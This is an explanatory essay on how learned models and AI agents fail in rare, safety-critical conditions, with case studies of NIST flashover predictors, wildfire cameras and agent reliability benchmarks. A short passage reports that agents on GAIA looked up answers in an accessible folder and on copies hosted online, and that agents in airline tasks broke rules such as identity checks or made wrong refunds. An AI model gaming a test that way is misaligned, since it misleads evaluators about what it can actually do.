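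*AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a stricter view from the writer of a book on driverless vehicles, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. But drug trial monitors normally compare deaths among patients who received the drug with deaths among those who did not. The same test would favour a car that prevents more deaths than it causes. Harm to people who would otherwise have been safe is a strong reason to find out who bears the risk and reduce it, but a rule against ever causing such harm would also rule out most medicines.

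#### Very large accidents

Thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross a junction where the signals were out. As Slotkin explains, the power cut led to requests coming in faster than the staff could answer, and cars stopped in the road, several of them together at some junctions.

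Nobody was hurt, and Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. Slotkin considers the alarm over the incident exaggerated, since about 115 Americans die on the roads on an average day. According to Hatlestad, the city's mayor worries that stalled cars could block fire engines and ambulances in a real emergency. The cars stopped without crashing that night, but this doesn't show whether they would have blocked emergency crews responding to a large fire.

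Expected deaths alone may also be the wrong measure for such events. One death a year and 100 deaths once a century have the same average, but the British limits for broadly acceptable risk are much stricter for accidents that could kill many people. A few good years are weak evidence about an accident that happens once a century, because most records that short contain none. A plant owner who replaces varied local safeguards with copies of one model could see fewer accidents every year until a single fault disables all the copies at once.

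## How learned models fail in rare conditions

A learned model's errors tend to cluster in unusual conditions, and dangerous conditions are nearly always unusual. This is partly because of the training data, and partly because of how developers choose between models and how far they trust a model's stated confidence. Language models pose another difficulty because they can respond differently to the same request.

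### Too few dangerous examples

If 10 of 100,000 training images show a room close to flashover, getting all 10 wrong hardly changes a model's total error, so training does little to correct those mistakes. A large model can also fit the 10 images by memorising details peculiar to them, which won't help it with new images of rooms close to flashover.

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2020), Bingyi Kang and colleagues measured how a network's accuracy differs between common and rare categories. They used a version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, in which the most common category had 1,280 training images and the rarest had five. They tested their network on equal numbers of images from every category. It was right 65.9% of the time for categories with more than 100 training images, but 7.7% of the time for those with fewer than 20.

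The researchers then retrained only the last stage of the network, showing it every category equally often. Accuracy rose to 27.4% on the rare categories and fell to 61.8% on the common ones. The network had therefore already learned something useful about the rare objects, but its last stage was biased towards the common ones. Rebalancing can correct such a bias without adding any information that the few rare examples lack.

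Image models have improved a lot since 2020, partly because developers now start from networks trained on much larger image collections. This helps most with a rare case when the collection includes something similar.

### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Sometimes only the mix of situations changes. Suppose a model reads 99.9% of camera images correctly in clear air and 90% in smoke. If 1% of its images are smoky, its average accuracy is 99.8%. During a fire, when half the images are smoky, its average accuracy falls to about 95%. An engineer who has measured both accuracies can predict this drop by changing the weights in the average.

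In other cases the situations themselves look different, for example because of a new camera or a different fuel. The model's accuracy on each kind of situation then changes too, and only new tests can measure by how much. Researchers found this when a flashover model did badly on bedroom fires.

Even a small shift in the data can lower a model's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the old one.

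However, the models that did best on the old test also tended to do best on the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern much more widely. It compared many models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The two were strongly correlated across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

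This is good evidence that average accuracy is worth improving. If a developer knows nothing else about two smoke detectors, the more accurate one will probably do better in an unfamiliar building. But the correlation only indicates which model will do better, and that model can still lose many points of accuracy. Both measurements are also averages, which can hide failures in rare, dangerous conditions. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including some artificially degraded images and a set of tissue images.

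The National Academies committee explains that conventional safety arguments also depend on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered. Designers can list the conditions that affect a conventional level switch, such as temperature and type of fuel, but they may not know which features of a scene affect a camera model.

### Incidental cues

A model can score well by using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could therefore do well on the combined data by recognising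 which hospital an image came from, without recognising the disease.

The researchers found that a network could identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. They also compared the pneumonia network's scores for pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. The patient with pneumonia scored higher in about 93% of pairs from the original two sources, but in only about 82% of pairs from a third source, in Indiana. Differences between the patients may explain some of the drop, but the cue that came from mixing the two sources was no use in Indiana.

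Suppose a developer trains a leak detector for a fuel depot on films of staged leaks, and people in yellow jackets stand near the pipe in every film. The model may learn to detect the jackets instead of the leaks. It would then pass a test on more films from the same exercise but miss a leak at night when nobody is there. A tester can check for this with films of leaks without jackets and jackets without leaks, but only after suspecting that the jackets matter.

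### Underspecification

Many different models can fit the same training data equally well, so the data and the test score don't determine how a model will behave in conditions that neither covers. This is called *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training 50 image-recognition networks with the same design on the same data. The networks differed only in the random choices made during training, such as their starting numbers.

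On the ordinary ImageNet test, the networks averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the images, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A developer could learn almost nothing from the ordinary test about which network performed best on pixelated images.

This is consistent with the correlation that Miller and colleagues found, because they compared models across a wide range of accuracies, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy. A large gain on an ordinary test probably carries over to shifted data, but if two models tie on that test, either could be safer in smoke.

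Because of underspecification, a retrained model may behave differently in rare conditions even if its test score is unchanged. The plant owner would therefore have to repeat the tests for those conditions after retraining, even if the new version seems identical in everyday use.

### Overconfidence

Many models give a confidence with each answer, such as "no smoke, 98%" from a fire detector. In a typical image classifier, the confidences for the categories the developers chose add up to 100%. If there is no category for "unlike anything in training", the full 100% is still divided among the existing categories.

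In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel gave random noise to a network that recognised handwritten digits. The network classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. A smoke-detection model could be similarly confident that there is no smoke when mud covers the camera lens. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but it can miss some of them.

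A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so a detector that is well calibrated in clean offices may be badly overconfident in a dusty mill.

### Agents that vary between runs

An ordinary image classifier gives practically the same output each time it gets the same image. A *language model* writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, for example to search the web or change a database. A small difference in an early step can lead to a completely different series of actions.

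Developers can reduce the variation by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely next piece of output. Identical runs can still differ, because the server rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how many other requests it is processing.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure such behaviour. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer requests. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because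 earlier researchers had found errors in them.

The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team also gave them five rewordings of each task, made their tools fail with a 20% probability, and changed the format of the data they received. After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The study groups the measurements into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Main finding |
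|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether identical runs had the same result, similar steps and similar costs | Results varied between runs for all models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remained after tool faults, format changes or rewording | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording hurt some of them |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matched the success rate and distinguished successes from failures | The match improved in newer models, but the ability to distinguish did not improve on GAIA |
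| Safety | How often agents broke rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious this was | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

#### Measuring consistency

The researchers calculate whether results repeat with this formula:

outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2 × share of runs that succeeded − 1)²

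Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all or none of them, 0.36 if it succeeds in four or one, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three or two.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed in 60% of their runs. The first always solves six of the tasks and always fails the other four, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second succeeds three times out of five on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.04. An owner can find out which tasks the first agent fails and avoid using it for them. The second agent could pass a single test of any task and then fail the same task in real use.

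Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, an agent scoring 0.87 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks. An agent scoring 0.55 did so on about half to two-thirds of them.

An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing regularly. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80. The lowest score, 0.55, belonged to an agent that succeeded about half the time. In a protective device, a miss that happens every time is easier to find than an occasional one, but just as dangerous if nobody tests for it.

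#### Small gains in reliability

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although all the newly tested models were noticeably more accurate.

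How much this matters for safety depends on what goes into the average. Tool faults and format changes hardly affected most of the models, so those scores had little room to rise. The consistency score also counts whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order, which is useful for an audit but may not affect whether a valve closes. The researchers left rule-breaking, where progress was clearest, out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. For example, an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

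The confidence result is more worrying for anyone who plans to have a system hand over to a person when it is unsure. The tracker reports the probability that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 80% of tasks, scored 0.54. A model that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to predict which tasks it will fail.

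Two models can succeed equally often and still differ in how predictably they fail, so reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that.

#### Limits of the study

The researchers list several weaknesses in their study. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team tried only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. The language model they used to judge rule-breaking makes mistakes. Other researchers might choose different measures or combine them differently. The team set the temperature to zero for models that allow it, which may make agents look more consistent than they are at settings chosen for accuracy. The researchers called the findings tentative when they announced the study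 in Normal Tech's *New Paper*.

The team also had to fix the GAIA test. Agents could open a folder that contained the correct answers, and some had looked them up on websites that hosted copies. Princeton reports that the final version prevents both. Without these fixes, a high score could have depended on something that would be missing in real use, as with the hospital X-rays.

The newest models in the study are from mid-2026. It does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later releases such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so its findings may not hold for them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, an early review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it suggests that greater ability doesn't guarantee dependable behaviour.

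### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers often report whether an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at a task, which they call pass@k. A stricter measure, pass^k, is whether it succeeds in all *k*. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

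An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but its chance of succeeding in all eight is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

Runs are independent if a failure in one makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. This may be roughly true for repeated runs of one task, but it is usually false across a set of tasks, because some are harder than others. If an agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, and each task is run eight times, it succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of tasks. More attempts don't help, because the share of tasks it solves at least once is also 90%.

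Real agents' failures depend partly on the task and partly on chance. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes GPT-5's results on software tasks that take human experts 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would succeed in all eight runs on about 33% of all the tasks. If every run were an independent coin toss, that figure would be 0.4%.

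Measuring whether a model succeeds at least once in several attempts is useful when someone can recognise a good result and throw away the others. For example, a programmer can ask for eight versions of a program and keep the one that passes its tests. But a safety function usually has to work on the first attempt, every time it is needed. If an agent fails to close the valve on a filling tank, a second attempt helps only if something detects the failure before the petrol reaches the top.

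### What a time horizon says about reliability

METR compares agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time. Both use human working time to measure a task's difficulty, and they don't measure how long an agent can safely work alone.

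To calculate them, METR times human experts on more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)

The number *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore reduced the horizon by a factor of more than five. METR has since measured much more capable models and warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

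An 80% success rate means one failure in five. The earlier tank example allowed the overfill protection to fail on at most one demand in 200, which is one-fortieth of that failure rate. Even SIL 1 allows no more than one failure in ten demands.

With the two GPT-5 figures, *b* is about 0.8, and the curve reaches 99.5% success at tasks of around 12 seconds. Reaching 99.5% on 25-minute tasks would require horizons about 120 times as long as GPT-5's, or roughly seven doublings. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at lower rates. Seven doublings would take about four years at the original paper's rate of one every seven months, or a little over two years at the more recent rate of one every four months.

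These calculations only illustrate the size of the gap, because nobody has shown that the curve holds that far out. METR publishes no 99% horizon, explaining that estimating one would require many more very short tasks and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve may be wrong at ordinary lengths too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in that range, so a small change in its measured success could change the horizon substantially.

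The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how reliable any one model is.

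Unlike real work, the tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates also differed by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's figures support this claim for research tasks, but they also show rapid improvement.

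*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). An incident commander's decision to withdraw a crew also depends on judgement, and often nobody can tell at the time whether it was right.

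Task length is also a poor measure of difficulty for many safety functions. An operator with a working gauge needs only seconds to see that a tank is too full. Cases where the gauge has stuck or two instruments disagree are harder, but may take no longer. An agent that can complete day-long programming tasks could still miss one in ten overfills at a particular depot.

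## Firefighting: flashover warnings and smoke detection

A fire that starts in one sofa can spread to the whole room within seconds, which is called flashover. Hot gas and smoke collect under the ceiling and radiate heat onto everything below. Flashover usually follows once that layer reaches roughly 600 °C, and firefighters rarely survive it even in full protective gear.

Crews rely on experience to recognise when flashover is close. One sign is flames spreading across the ceiling outside the burning room, but smoke can hide them. It can take a firefighter years to learn to read such signs. In NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger* (2021), Christopher Brown, a fire researcher and volunteer firefighter, says he doesn't think crews have many tools for predicting flashover at the scene.

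The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed several models that use temperatures from a building's heat detectors to warn crews of flashover. These detectors are common in commercial buildings. Homes can have them too, but NIST engineer Andy Tam gave no figure when Federal News Network asked him how many do.

### Heat detectors fail before flashover

Most heat detectors stop giving reliable readings at around 150 °C, about 450 °C below the temperature at which flashover occurs. To predict flashover, a model has to rely on the temperature rise before the detector failed and the readings from other rooms.

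Detectors in other rooms help only if heat can reach them. In *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*, Tam, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined which detectors their model relied on in different fires. For a kitchen fire, the detectors in the dining room, living room and hallway were the most useful substitutes for the kitchen detector. For a bedroom fire with all the bedroom doors shut, only the detector in the burning bedroom was useful, and the fire destroys that detector first.

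The warning also has to come early enough for firefighters to get out. A firefighter crawling below the heat takes about 10 seconds to cover 3 metres, so 30 seconds' notice is enough for about 9 metres and a minute for about 18. Any delay in sending the warning or reacting to it shortens these distances.

### P-Flash in simulated fires

Real flashovers are too rare and too poorly recorded to train a model on, and burning down thousands of houses would cost too much. P-Flash, NIST's first flashover model to be tested on real house fires, was therefore trained on computer-simulated fires. *Predicting Flashover Occurrence Using Surrogate Temperature Data* (Fu, Tam and colleagues, 2021) describes 5,041 simulated fires in a single-storey house with three bedrooms, a living room, a dining room and a kitchen. The simulator divides the air in each room into a hot upper layer and a cooler lower one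 and calculates how their temperatures change.

The researchers varied the room where the fire started, the chair or mattress that burned, and which doors and windows were open. Each room had one heat detector just below the ceiling. The detectors failed at 250 °C, a more generous limit than the 150 °C that NIST gives as usual.

They trained P-Flash on 4,033 of the fires, used 504 to adjust it and kept another 504 for the final test. In the test, P-Flash used recent temperatures from all the working detectors to predict whether flashover would occur within the next 60 seconds. It was right 86.5% of the time.

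That figure comes from a test with equal numbers of moments just before flashover and moments when flashover was further off. P-Flash missed 10.8% of the moments in the last minute before flashover. These figures imply that it also gave a false alarm at about 16% of the other moments. A second version, trained to look only 30 seconds ahead, was right 81.8% of the time and missed 14.4% of the moments before flashover.

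P-Flash can miss a flashover at one moment and still warn the crew at another. With a check every 15 seconds, it has four chances to give a warning in the last minute before flashover. The four checks are likely to fail together because they use nearly the same temperatures from the same fire. If their errors were independent, P-Flash would almost never miss all four. The share of missed moments therefore doesn't show in how many fires the warning comes too late or not at all, which is what a crew needs to know.

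False alarms would be more common in use than in the test because the last minute before flashover is only a small part of a fire. Suppose a room flashes over after 20 minutes and P-Flash checks it 80 times. At the test's error rates, it would give three or four correct warnings and about 12 false ones. Some of the false warnings would do little harm. According to NIST, the false alarms in the test were cases where P-Flash predicted flashover too early, and a crew that leaves two minutes before flashover has still made a good decision.

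### Thirteen real house fires

The researchers then tested the 30-second version of P-Flash on real fires from 13 experiments. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US safety-testing organisation, had carried out the experiments in a house with the same layout as the simulated one. The fires started in a living-room sofa, a kitchen cabinet or a bedroom mattress. For each fire, the researchers tested P-Flash 30 and 15 seconds before flashover and at two moments when flashover was not imminent.

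| Where the fire started | Fires | Correct 30 seconds before flashover | Correct 15 seconds before flashover | Correct at other moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 5 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Kitchen | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bedroom | 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |

In the bedroom fires, P-Flash missed seven of the eight moments when it should have given a warning. Its average accuracy for those fires is still 56%, because it was right at every moment when no warning was due. A device that never gave a warning would score 50%.

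The balance of errors also reversed in the real house fires, where the table implies ten misses and only two false alarms. In simulation, false alarms had outnumbered misses by about three to two, which NIST had welcomed because a false alarm is safer than a false sense of security.

#### Why the bedroom fires were different

Fu and colleagues blame the *enclosure effect*. A mattress in a small room burns faster as the room heats up, because the hot surroundings make it release flammable gas more quickly. The simulator's burning rates came from experiments with furniture burning in the open. In the real bedroom fires, the temperature rose nearly twice as fast as in the simulated ones, so P-Flash's training data did not contain fires of this kind. The burning wood in the kitchen was less sensitive to the effect, and temperatures there stayed within the simulated range.

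In two of the four bedroom fires, every door and window was shut. In the other two, the front door and the bedroom window were open, although NIST describes the bedroom fires as burning behind closed doors. P-Flash missed all four at 30 seconds, so closed doors cannot fully explain the misses.

Before using the simulator, the researchers had compared its temperatures with measurements from two real fires in the living room of a house of this type. The typical error was about 30 °C in one and 10 °C in the other. But both fires came from gas burners, whose heat output the experimenters set with a valve, so it didn't rise as the room got hotter. The check therefore showed that the simulator could calculate how heat spreads through the house, but not whether it had the right burning rate for a mattress in a bedroom. Tam and colleagues add that the simulator's temperatures were within 6% of measurements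 on average in more than 15 other sets of experiments. This supports its calculation of temperatures when a fire's heat output is known, but in the bedrooms the simulator had the burning rate wrong.

More simulations of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. The 504 test fires used the same burning rates as the training fires, so a high score on them only showed that P-Flash had learned how fires behave in the simulator.

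#### An unresolved point about the kitchen

The perfect kitchen score may also be less impressive than it looks. Fu and colleagues describe all 13 experiments as flashover fires, but in a later paper on the same experiments, Tam and colleagues state that two of the four kitchen fires never flashed over. The score could cover only two real flashovers, or it could count two false alarms as correct predictions. The first paper's overall results don't show which is true, because its 64% at 15 seconds matches a count of 11 flashovers, while its 54% at 30 seconds matches 13.

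### The second version of P-Flash

The team simulated more than 110,000 fires in the same house for P-Flashv2, and 25,853 of them reached flashover. The new simulations included fires against walls and in corners, where the simulator doubles or quadruples the heat output, and windows that broke in the heat. The team also assumed that detectors fail at 150 °C, so the new model had less information than the first.

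In simulation, the 30-second setting missed 3.1% of the moments before flashover, compared with 14.4% for the first P-Flash. The false alarm rate hardly changed, at about 21% of the other moments.

Tam and colleagues then tested P-Flashv2 on the same 13 real fires. With the 30-second setting, it recognised every flashover both 30 and 15 seconds ahead, including those in the bedrooms. With the 60-second setting, it missed one bedroom flashover 60 seconds ahead but recognised it by 45 seconds ahead. This is a large improvement. Some of the new simulated fires may have grown as fast as the real bedroom fires.

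However, the team already knew from these 13 fires that bedrooms were the problem when it published the second version, so the fires were no longer a fresh test of its choices, even though the model never trained on the real temperatures. A model that misses one flashover in five would still recognise 11 in a row about 9% of the time.

The remaining weakness was false alarms, mostly in the two kitchen fires that never flashed over. At the 60-second setting, P-Flashv2 wrongly predicted flashover at 10 of the 16 moments the team tested in those fires. All the doors and windows were shut, and the temperature peaked after about 15 minutes, then fell. P-Flashv2's input data showed no sign of this, because the kitchen detector had already passed 150 °C and the bedrooms had hardly warmed up.

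The team explains that its simulated fires all started on the floor, whereas these fires began higher up, in a cabinet, and proposes adding raised fires to the training data. It could also add fires that did not reach flashover. It left out roughly 84,000 of these and took all its training examples from the 25,853 simulated fires that did. The model therefore learned to distinguish early moments from late ones in fires that were going to flash over, but had no examples of fires that died down.

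Better training data may not be enough. Up to 150 °C, temperatures in the two fires that died down rose much as they did in the two kitchen fires that flashed over. If the readings are almost identical, no model can reliably tell the fires apart from those readings alone. It would also need, for example, a detector that survives higher temperatures or a sensor that shows whether a window is open.

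These false alarms matter because a fire that is running out of oxygen may give a crew time to search the house.

### Other floor plans

Both versions of P-Flash work for only one house. A fire crew may arrive at any kind of building without knowing its layout. In NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters* (2022), Tam says a building with 13 or 14 rooms could be extremely difficult for the earlier model.

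NIST's next model, FlashNet, represents a home as a network of connected points. The researchers simulated more than 41,000 fires in 17 types of home, trained the model on nearly 25,000 of them and used the rest to adjust and test it. FlashNet's best accuracy was 92.1%, with 30 seconds' warning. Tam, Fu and colleagues (2022) report in *A Spatial Temporal Graph Neural Network Model for Predicting Flashover* that, with detector readings only up to 150 °C, it outperformed five other models.

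FlashNet's 92.1% accuracy counts both missed flashovers and false alarms as errors, so it does not give the miss rate. NIST reports that FlashNet had the fewest misses of the models compared, but neither NIST's announcement nor the paper's abstract gives the rate. If half the test moments came just before flashover, the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 15.8%, depending on how the errors were split between misses and false alarms. The split can be very uneven. In simulation at the 30-second setting, P-Flashv2 was wrong 12.3% of the time overall, with a miss rate of 3.1% and a false alarm rate of about 21%.

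FlashNet's results also came entirely from simulated fires. Its test covered many more layouts than P-Flash's, but adding floor plans does not correct a simulation that uses the wrong burning rate. Tam said at the time that the team would have to build and burn its own structures, with real sensors in them, before anyone could use the model at real fires.

In later NIST work, *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can learn a new layout from far fewer fires, which would make it easier to adapt to more homes. The April 2025 project page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Smart Firefighting* includes tests in controlled settings in its research plan but gives no results from real fires. *Machine Learning Based Forecasting for Building Fires* (Tam, Fang and Ding, 2026)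 summarises a series of NIST projects that still rely on synthetic data. The 13 UL fires therefore matter more than the tens of thousands of simulated ones when judging whether these models would work in a burning house.

NIST has also tried to explain its models' predictions, and reports that a method called DeepLIFT can show which detectors influenced a flashover prediction, and when. This could reveal that a model relies on a detector in an irrelevant room. It would be less likely to reveal the bedroom problem, because P-Flash could have used the right detector and still learned the wrong rate of temperature rise.

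### What a crew could gain

Despite these results, a warning system that misses many flashovers could still be useful. Suppose crews in a city recognise half of all flashovers in time. A model that gives timely warning of 60% of the others would raise that share to 80%.

This gain depends on crews watching the fire as carefully as before. P-Flash failed to predict any bedroom flashovers 30 seconds ahead, so in a bedroom fire it would have added nothing to what a crew could see. If the crew took the lack of a warning to mean that the room was safe, and so recognised only 40 flashovers in 100 instead of 50, the device would make bedroom fires more dangerous. A fire service could reduce this risk by telling crews that the lack of a warning is never a reason to stay.

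A fire service could also begin with uses that put nobody at additional risk. Tam suggests that crews could use the predictions on the way to a fire to plan their attack and search. The service could also record predictions at real fires without showing them to anyone, and compare them afterwards with what happened. This would provide the realistic test data that the researchers lack, but slowly, because flashovers are rare.

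### Wildfire cameras

Cameras that look for wildfires are already in daily use. The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras, many on mountaintops, and works with the state fire agency, CAL FIRE. The company Pano AI sells a similar service to fire agencies and power companies.

Software searches the camera images for smoke and alerts a person to possible fires. Staff in a CAL FIRE command centre review ALERTCalifornia's alerts, while Pano AI's own analysts check alerts before passing them to the customer. The reviewer checks whether the apparent smoke is dust, fog or a permitted burn, and can compare views from several cameras to locate it. A dispatcher then decides whether to send a crew.

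The reviewers are necessary because nearly all the images show no fire. If 1,000 cameras each take one image a minute, the software assesses 1.44 million images a day. A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Reviewers can remove most of them, but they add delay and may dismiss a real fire. If the software detects 95% of fires and reviewers accept 95% of those, the system reports about 90% of fires.

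#### Fires found and fires missed

Operators of these networks often publicise how many fires they have found, or how many they found before the first emergency call. These counts are good evidence of a benefit. A camera that detects a fire at night in an empty forest may give the only warning, and crews can put out a small fire much more easily than a large one.

But the counts don't give a detection rate. A camera network that finds 900 fires has a detection rate of 90% if 1,000 fires occurred within its view, but 30% if 3,000 did. To calculate the rate, someone has to find the fires that the cameras missed.

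One way to estimate recall is to use a separate record of fires, such as emergency calls. Suppose callers report 400 fires within view of the cameras, and the cameras also found 300 of these. That suggests a recall of 75%, but only for the kinds of fire that people report. Fires near roads and towns have more witnesses than fires in remote valleys, and the cameras may do better or worse in remote areas. Satellite images and fire investigators' records could fill some of the gaps. The evaluator would also need a time limit, because an alert that arrives an hour after the first call should not count as a success.

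#### Night, fog and wind

At night, a camera may have to detect a glow instead of a column of smoke. Fog can hide both. Strong wind flattens the smoke and shakes the camera, and it also makes fires spread faster. Californian power companies sometimes cut power in high winds to stop their lines from starting fires, so a camera without backup power could fail on the days when it matters most.

An independent evaluation would therefore need separate figures for these conditions, including misses, false alarms and the time from first visible smoke to dispatch. A fire agency might find that a camera network that works very well on clear afternoons adds little on windy nights. The agency would still have good reason to use the cameras, but not to close a staffed lookout or reduce patrols on those nights.

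### Standard fires for smoke detectors

Ordinary smoke detectors have to pass tests with real fires before they go on sale. Under the European standard EN 54-7, testers fix detectors to the ceiling of a room about 10 metres long, 7 metres wide and 4 metres high. They then light prescribed fires beneath the detectors, including smouldering wood and cotton, burning polyurethane foam and a burning liquid fuel. Each detector must sound the alarm before the smoke or combustion products reach a set limit. Other tests expose detectors to conditions such as heat, damp and vibration.

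Standardising the fires lets different laboratories repeat them and compare products. Their variety matters because smouldering and flaming fires produce different smoke, and a detector that responds quickly to one may respond slowly to the other.

Some standards also test for false alarms. The US standard for home smoke alarms, UL 217, includes a test in which hamburgers cook under a grill and the alarm must stay silent until the smoke reaches a certain density. The test is partly meant to prevent missed fires, since people who are tired of cooking alarms often remove the battery.

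Passing these tests shows that a detector can respond to four kinds of fire in one room. It doesn't establish a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because the tests don't measure how often the detector will work after ten years of dust, behind a closed door or in a corner that smoke reaches late. Installation and maintenance standards cover some of these conditions, but they help only if owners follow them.

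Video fire detectors, which look for smoke or flames in camera images, undergo similar tests with prescribed fires in view of the camera. Passing such a test is weaker evidence for a detector that uses a learned model than for an ordinary smoke detector. A common type of smoke detector shines light into a small chamber and measures how much the smoke scatters. The colour of the room's walls doesn't affect it, so a few test fires are good evidence of how it will respond to similar smoke elsewhere. A learned video detector may also respond to the background, the lighting or the movement of people, so it could detect every test fire against a plain laboratory wall and miss the same smoke in front of a bright window in a steel mill.

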